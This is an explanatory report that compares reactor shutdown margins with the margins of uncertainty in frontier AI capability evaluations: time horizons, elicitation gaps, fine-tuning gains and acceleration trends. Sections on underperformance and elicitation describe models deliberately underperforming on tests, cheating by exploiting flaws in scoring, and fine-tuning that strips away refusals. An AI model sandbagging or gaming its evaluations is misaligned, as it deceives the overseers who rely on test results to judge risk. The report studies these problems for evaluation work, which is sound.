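Start-up can also reveal mistakes in the reactor description that engineers entered into the code. INL's *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (2024) describes how the designers of a Japanese test reactor, the HTTR, mispredicted how much fuel it needed to become critical. Their models did not accurately represent nitrogen impurities in the fuel blocks and boron impurities in the graphite. More accurate nuclear data would not have fixed this error in the description of the materials.

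Mechanical faults also occur. Ng, Anzalone and their co-authors report that start-up testing at Belleville 2 in France in 2017 revealed a rod that would not go in fully because a worn part was blocking it.

### Comparing measured and predicted reactivity

A reactor running steadily serves as a critical experiment on its own fuel, because its actual k is known to be 1. Operators measure the boron concentration that keeps k at 1, compare it with the concentration predicted for that point in the cycle, and express the difference as reactivity.

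Under the model rules for Westinghouse plants, measured reactivity must be within 1 per cent of the prediction. Operators check this after each refuelling, before the reactor exceeds low power, and then after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation, unless the plant has its own approved schedule. For the US EPR, a deviation of 1 per cent corresponds to roughly 100 ppm of boron. That limit rests on engineering judgement. It is larger than both the deviations expected in normal operation and the errors in measuring boron, so false alarms should be rare.

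In a running reactor, operators have already adjusted the boron to make k equal to 1, so a permitted deviation of 1 per cent does not simply subtract from a required shutdown margin of 1.3 per cent. The deviation suggests that the same model may also be wrong about rod worth or the effects of cooling. It has a more direct effect after shutdown, when operators calculate the margin from the boron concentration and other conditions.

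Plants may adjust the predictions to match the measurements during the first 60 days' worth of full-power operation after refuelling. The NRC has explained that the adjusted values then become the new predictions. This makes later drift easier to see but removes the original disagreement from later comparisons. The notes for the US EPR therefore allow the adjustment only if the first measurements agree reasonably well with the predictions.

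### When the limits are exceeded

If measured and predicted reactivity differ by more than 1 per cent, engineers have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis, decide whether the reactor can keep running, and set any restrictions or extra checks it needs. If they can't finish in time, operators must shut the reactor down within another six hours.

The cause may be as simple as a boron sample taken under different conditions from those the prediction assumed. It may also be a physical change in the core or a fault in the model, in which case engineers have to correct the problem or revise the calculation. The reactor can keep running during those seven days because an accident in that time is unlikely.

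Operators have much less time to act if the shutdown margin itself is too small. In a subcritical reactor, they normally check the margin every 24 hours from the boron concentration, rod positions, temperature, burnup, and xenon and samarium levels. If the margin is below the limit, the NRC model rules require them to start adding boron within 15 minutes. In an example for the US EPR, pumping in concentrated boric acid at 45 gallons (170 litres) a minute increases the margin by 1 per cent reactivity in about 27 minutes.

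If a rod becomes inoperable while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to confirm that the margin is adequate or start adding boron. They must shut the reactor down within six hours even if the margin is adequate.

### Temperature feedback

In addition to the shutdown margin, US rules require that the core of a reactor at power tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. As the power rises, the fuel heats up and its uranium-238 captures more neutrons, which lowers k. Hotter water is also less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which usually lowers k further. This negative feedback acts even if the rods don't move and the operators do nothing.

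Negative temperature feedback can't replace the shutdown margin, because the same effects raise k when the reactor cools. The water's feedback is strongest near the end of a cycle. It resists a rise in power most then, but it also adds back the most reactivity as the reactor cools after a trip, so the rods have more to offset.

Boron in the water weakens the feedback. When the water expands, it carries some of the boron out of the core, and losing this absorber raises k. With enough boron, heating the water could raise k overall. Millstone therefore limits the boron concentration during operation and uses absorbers built into the fuel assemblies to control some of the reactivity at the start of a cycle. Heating the water must never raise k at full power, but it may raise k slightly at lower power.

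## How far AI evaluations fall short of true capability

People who test AI models have no known value to compare a result with, unlike the operators of a running reactor. A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been set up badly by the testers, or may have performed below its ability.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to leave margins for uncertainty in their estimates. How wide these need to be depends on the size and direction of the errors, which have four main sources:

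| Source of error | Effect on the capability estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance in the selection of tasks and in the model's attempts | Either way |
| Tasks that differ from the real activity | Either way, but often too high |
| Weak elicitation | Too low |
| Performance below the model's ability | Too low |

Running more tasks of the same kind reduces only the error due to chance.

### Time horizons and their intervals

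METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

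success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon of any model, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, this result could not have ruled out that the model had already passed it.

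The interval is wide partly because the test had few long tasks, and none that would take a person more than 30 hours. The upper end of 66 hours is therefore an extrapolation, like the uranium-233 trend line that extended to 50 eV although the experiments stopped at 10 eV. The roughly 230 tasks also come from only about 80 families. Tasks in the same family are similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks, as is also true of critical experiments on the same fuel. METR accounts for this by giving tasks in large families less weight and by resampling whole families when calculating the interval.

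In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but the team still concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

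### How much the analysis changes the answer

The interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for the choices analysts make. METR tried several alternative choices in its March analysis, and the blogger ErnestScribbler tried others in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026).

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in the fitting method | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
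| Fit other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Allow for random error in the human times | Down about 30% for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Count failed human attempts | Up 28 to 47% |

Most of METR's alternatives lower the estimate. One reason is that the human times are noisy. About a fifth of individual attempts differ from METR's best estimate of the task's true length by more than a factor of three. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, and the strongest models get credit for solving them. Counting failed human attempts raises the estimate, presumably because a task that some people failed is harder than it appears from the successful times alone.

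The fitted curve can also give a lower time horizon when a model's results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which extends it towards longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

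A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon a lot. Removing the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the test, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. A model can score too high on public tasks if it saw the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

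METR's alternatives generally stay inside the published interval. The larger danger is a systematic error in the human times. According to ErnestScribbler, if those times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate of horizons is much more certain, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. But a capability margin depends on a particular model's distance from a threshold, and an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor makes that distance wrong without changing the growth rate.

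Equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of "half the threshold" would be a different amount of capability in different parts of the scale.

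### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A time horizon is an average over tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model whose horizon is well below a threshold may still reliably complete the task that worries the developer.

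How reliable a model must be to pose a danger depends on the threat. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and try again needs only one success. If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of independent attempts, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Repetition helps less in practice, because it doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. A model working alone on a long task needs to be highly reliable at each step. If it gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only 54 per cent of the time.

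METR also estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.6 this was a little over an hour, against 12 hours at 50 per cent. Some of the difference comes from the gentle slope of the curve fitted to the results, and other reasonable curves put the 80 per cent horizon up to twice as high. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks and any faulty ones would affect the result much more.

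Whether a figure is too high or too low can therefore depend on its use. A 12-hour horizon overstates the length of task that anyone could rely on Opus 4.6 to finish alone, but it may understate what a persistent user could get from the model.

### Tidy tests and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and, for the most part, a program that can check the answer, while real work usually has neither. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

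METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

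In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the difference between benchmark results and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. These ratios are rough, and some of the difference may come from Naam's conversion of scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. Poor results at real work can also reflect weak elicitation, since a model may need information or tools that an employee already has.

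Unrepresentative tasks can also make capability look too low. A model may gain a new ability, such as operating a computer, that older benchmarks don't test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, therefore recommends that experts consider such abilities separately, even if the model's benchmark scores have fallen.

The forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in how closely they resemble the real danger. A relative assessment checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think most attackers lack. A threat simulation has people attempt a safe version of a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model helps them. Simulations rely least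 on guesses about which skills matter, but their sampling error can be large, so they need many participants to detect an effect reliably.

### One model, two setups

A model needs software to give it information, carry out its actions and keep track of what has happened. Changing this setup can affect a score more than moving to a new generation of model. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, normally tests every model with the same generic setup.

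OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games that the company looked through its attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew long enough. When OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

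OpenAI's later models show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the score of 100 per cent for that model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the public games, which were easier for it than the games used for its official score of 7.8 per cent.

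Closing these gaps took no unusual skill. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so ordinary customers had a better setup than the testers.

Diminishing returns from one kind of elicitation are also weak evidence about what another kind would achieve. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 54.8 per cent at high effort, and the next two increases in effort added only 4.5 and 3.4 points. A tester who saw these gains shrink might have concluded that the model could do little better than 63 per cent, but it scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with reasoning effort turned off, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

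These settings improve memory, and games played over many moves depend heavily on it. The effect would probably be much smaller on a list of separate questions, so the 25 to 37 points in the table are not a general estimate of the elicitation gap.

ARC Prize used a generic setup to make comparisons fair and weaknesses easy to see. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are acceptable if the developer did not create them for the test and every customer can use them. Using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but Chollet would accept that if testers report the settings and the cost.

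The choice of test setup also complicates comparisons between models. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to use the same prompting techniques for every model they compare, so that differences in scores reflect differences in the models. But the same setup can suit one model better than another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which was far above GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the standard setup but below its score with an adapted one. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI used the public games, but a developer that relied on the standard scores could have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

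### Evidence that elicitation was good enough

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks. Its staff use these to choose a setup that suits the model and to fix failures caused by the software rather than the model's limitations. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Using separate sets matters because tuning the setup on the final tasks could make the model look better than it is.

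After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget and whether it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR corrects the scores. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks, but people who use a model after its release have much longer to find a better setup.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to vary the wording of their prompts, repeat their runs, check that test questions were not in the training data, and compare results from different kinds of assessment. It also advises them to find out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous procedure may still be able to describe it accurately.

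These checks rule out particular causes of a low score. Reading failed attempts can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating runs in the same setup reduces random error but cannot reveal that the setup is poor. Agreement between very different setups is better evidence, though they may share a weakness. No published check proves that a model has shown the best it can do, so testers have to infer this from failing to find anything better.

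### Models that perform below their ability

Even a good setup gives too low a score if the model does not use its full ability. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it considered whether the model might be underperforming strategically. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and METR said the answers increased its confidence in the measurements. This evidence depends on the developer answering accurately and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing.

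The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to check whether a model with a low score is deliberately underperforming, and warns that they may increasingly have to consider abilities that make the tests less reliable. If a model underperforms on every task, running more tasks could narrow the confidence interval around its score, but the score would still be too low.

### Comparing early estimates with later ones

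To measure the bias in AI evaluations, researchers would have to compare early estimates of many models' capabilities with what people later showed those models could do. Some published results allow a limited comparison.

In January 2026 METR measured several older models again with a larger set of tasks and new testing software:

| Model | Change in time horizon |
|---|---|
| One version of GPT-4 | −57% |
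| Another version of GPT-4 | −35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | +55% |

The models had not changed, so the differences come entirely from the measurement. The four changes average only −6.5 per cent, but correcting by that average would have moved the estimates for both newer models in the wrong direction. Pooling experiments on uranium metal and uranium solutions similarly hid a difference between groups. The new measurements also made progress since 2023 look faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

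METR compares one estimate with another. The later one uses more tasks and is probably better, but nobody knows the true horizon of any of these models. The comparison also can't reveal an error that both rounds of testing share, such as overestimating how long people need to complete the tasks.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are closer to a measured elicitation gap, because a higher score on the same games shows that the lower one was not the model's best. The standard setup underestimated the three OpenAI models by 25, 37 and 30 points. But all three gaps come from one company's models on one benchmark, and OpenAI investigated the settings because the scores looked too low. Companies have less reason to publish a comparison in which changing the settings made no difference, so published gaps are likely to be larger than typical ones.

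For any one model, though, the true gap may be larger than the published one. A later AI score is only the best result achieved so far, whereas the k of a critical experiment is known. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent came from changing two settings, and changing a third might raise it again.

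## How AI capability changes after it has been measured

Used reactor fuel changes by itself, at rates engineers can calculate from half-lives. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until somebody trains it further. But people may still find better ways to use the model, and then the same weights can do more than they did in testing. A test result describes one set of weights in one setup, so a change to either can make the result out of date.

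### Changes to the model and to its setup

Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but is poor at following instructions. During post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Fine-tuning is a general name for further training on a smaller, more specialised set of material.

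| Route of change | Who can use it | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer | Changes them |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, some customers, anyone with a copy of the weights | Changes them |
| New tools and scaffolding | Any user | None |
| More computation at the time of use | Any user who can pay for it | None |
| Updates to a deployed model | The developer | May change the weights, the setup or both |

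Scaffolding is software that splits a task into steps, passes results back to the model and sometimes runs several copies of it at once. The ways capability can change after measurement overlap, since a developer may fine-tune a model to use a new tool. Some are easier for the developer to notice than others. A developer knows when it has retrained a model, but may never hear that a customer has written better scaffolding.

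### The first estimates of gains after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare these improvements. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score, and an enhancement raises that score. They estimated C′, the amount of training computation that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

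gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

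| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
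| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Many organisations that could not afford to train a leading model could therefore afford to improve one.

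These gains are hard to turn into a general allowance because, as the last two rows of the table show, the same fine-tuning can improve results on one test as much as multiplying the training computation by thousands, and have no effect on another. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, often could calculate only a lower bound, and did not know how much several enhancements would add in combination. They suggested that developers might use a "safety buffer", starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

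METR tested the combined effect directly in 2024, on 195 tasks. The base version of GPT-4 solved 5 per cent of them in a simple setup. OpenAI's post-trained version from June 2023 solved 30 per cent, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose between possible actions, and the system solved 38 per cent. This last gain was not statistically significant, because each score was uncertain by about six points.

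METR tentatively concluded that it's hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent. It also reasonably expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Its staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which did not offer reinforcement learning. They had also spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, so some of the 25 points they credited to OpenAI's post-training may have been available without it.

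### What reinforcement learning added

Newer data suggest that much room for improvement remained. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, 22 points would be about a year and a half of progress at the pace since 2024.

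The same pattern holds over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic saw a similar pattern. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, which is a drawback of using loss as a limit.

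These comparisons are between different models, which can differ even when their loss is the same, so they can't show how far anyone could have pushed the original GPT-4. They do show that a developer who took METR's eight points as the typical gain still to come would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could do with base models of about that quality. Davidson and colleagues estimated the cost of small fine-tuning jobs in 2023, so we can't use their figures to work out who could afford reinforcement learning on the scale that produced o3.

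### More computation at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can pay for more of them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with more reasoning effort. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best or most common answer.

How much this helps depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 2,000 on two maths benchmarks from cleaned training data combined with majority voting. OpenAI researchers tried voting on two biology tests in 2025 and found it made no difference. Voting can correct occasional mistakes on questions the model usually gets right, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes only make that answer more likely to win.

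The gain from extra computation may also depend on the model. Three researchers suggest in a METR research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models differ in how efficiently they use additional output. If they are right, an allowance for extra computation that was sufficient for last year's model may be too small for this year's, even if nobody uses more computation.

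Outside the laboratory, it can be difficult to tell whether an improvement comes from a better model or a bigger budget. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

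This apparent leap in the model's ability to find flaws may partly reflect the programme's free use, worth up to $100 million. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was than its predecessors on a fixed budget.

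### Worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing the models as released would not have shown how capable an attacker could make them. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars of computing, though not enough to train such a model from scratch.

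The fine-tuned model still performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology it performed slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High.

This result ranks the model but doesn't measure how far below the threshold it was. On a set of outside biology tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the gap between models below and above the threshold may not have been large. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but they didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like more of an advance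 than it was.

### Why released weights are different

If a developer runs a model on its own computers and later finds that the model is more capable than the tests suggested, the developer can restrict who uses it, block some requests, stop offering fine-tuning or withdraw the model. Any of these can make up for a margin that turned out to be too small.

None of them works on weights that other people have copied or stolen. The developer can't recall the copies, see what people are doing with them, or stop anyone from training away the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues refer to a "lack of meaningful post-release interventions".

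Meanwhile, anyone who holds a copy of the old weights can use better scaffolding, new fine-tuning methods and cheaper computing as they become available. The most capable version anyone has built can only improve, so its distance from a fixed threshold can only shrink. A margin for released weights therefore has to be large enough on the day of release to cover everything people later learn to do with them. OpenAI's study used the best methods the company had in August 2025, which makes it a stronger test than most, but it could not cover methods invented later.

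The harm a released model adds may nevertheless fall over time, because better models appear and defenders adapt. The spread of capable models also limits what one developer can achieve by holding back. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) now believe nobody can restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to benign users.

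### Changes behind an unchanged name

A company that runs its own model can also replace it without changing the name that customers see. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

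The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other, and neither habit requires the ability to recognise primes. They raised a similar objection to a programming test, in which the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running as submitted, although the code itself might have been correct.

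Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. This too is a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given request), and GPT-4's capability might not have changed.

A safety test has to distinguish a model's capability from its tendency to refuse. If an update makes a model refuse more often, its scores on dangerous tasks will fall even though its capability is unchanged. In OpenAI's study, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and some of the improvement from fine-tuning came simply from removing the refusals. An update may also add an ability that the old tests miss.

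Regular monitoring can at least detect that a model's answers have changed. For *ChatLog* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 language benchmarks every month, and some of them every day, but did not try to explain the changes they found. To learn whether capability has changed too, testers have to repeat the work of getting the model's best performance, which takes far longer than asking the same questions again.

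Confusion about versions has already affected judgements of dangerous capability. Testers evaluated two versions of Claude Mythos Preview under the same name: an early one from partway through development and the stronger one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and some people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI points out that these people weren't necessarily wrong about the version they had data on.

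### How steady progress is between generations

A developer who has to leave room for the next model, as well as for changes to the current one, needs to know how big the next step is likely to be. Past trends are the obvious guide. But the pace, or the best estimate of it, has risen on at least five measures:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Time of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | April 2024 |
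| METR's time horizons | – | 40% faster | October 2024 |
| Anthropic's own capability index | – | 1.9 times as fast | October 2025 |
| UK estimate of hacking ability | doubles in 8 months | doubles in 4.7 months | revised by February 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI, which links both changes to the rise of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it fitted several curves to past data and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

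In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months' progress at 15 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score a week later. The two models come from different companies, so a quirk of one company's training is less likely to explain the high scores. But two results from a single month aren't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or these models landed above it.

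The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is disputed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of it by helping with the research, but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times around the estimate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024) offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may just have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In 2024 progress sped up only in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up, by about a factor of two.

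The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time change of pace, the new rate is a reasonable basis for planning. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate may keep rising, and any margin based on it will be too small. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

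### The jump in exploiting software flaws

A general trend can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

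Both models scored close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the models were similar. The gap became clear only when harder tests appeared.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with its forecasts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster estimate, and the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the biggest improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, and continued progress on separate hacking puzzles.

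If capability doubles every eight months and a model is at half the threshold, a developer might expect eight months before a new model reaches it. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the developer would have only 4.7 months. A model seven months ahead of trend could also use up most of the original eight months on the day it appears.

### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is attractive as an early warning because developers can measure it before post-training begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like" and note the probability p that it assigns to the word that actually follows, such as "chocolate". Do this for N words or parts of words, and average the results:

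loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives this number for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own files. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 released models, the second 7.1 times as steep as the first. On the second line the number falls by 0.156 a year, which means that the model's typical probability for the correct next piece of text rises by about 17 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent on the first. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times.

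The steep line may only show OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line should flatten again. Problems with the measurement may also explain part of the steepness, since OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed how its models divide text into pieces during the period. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly and on different data.

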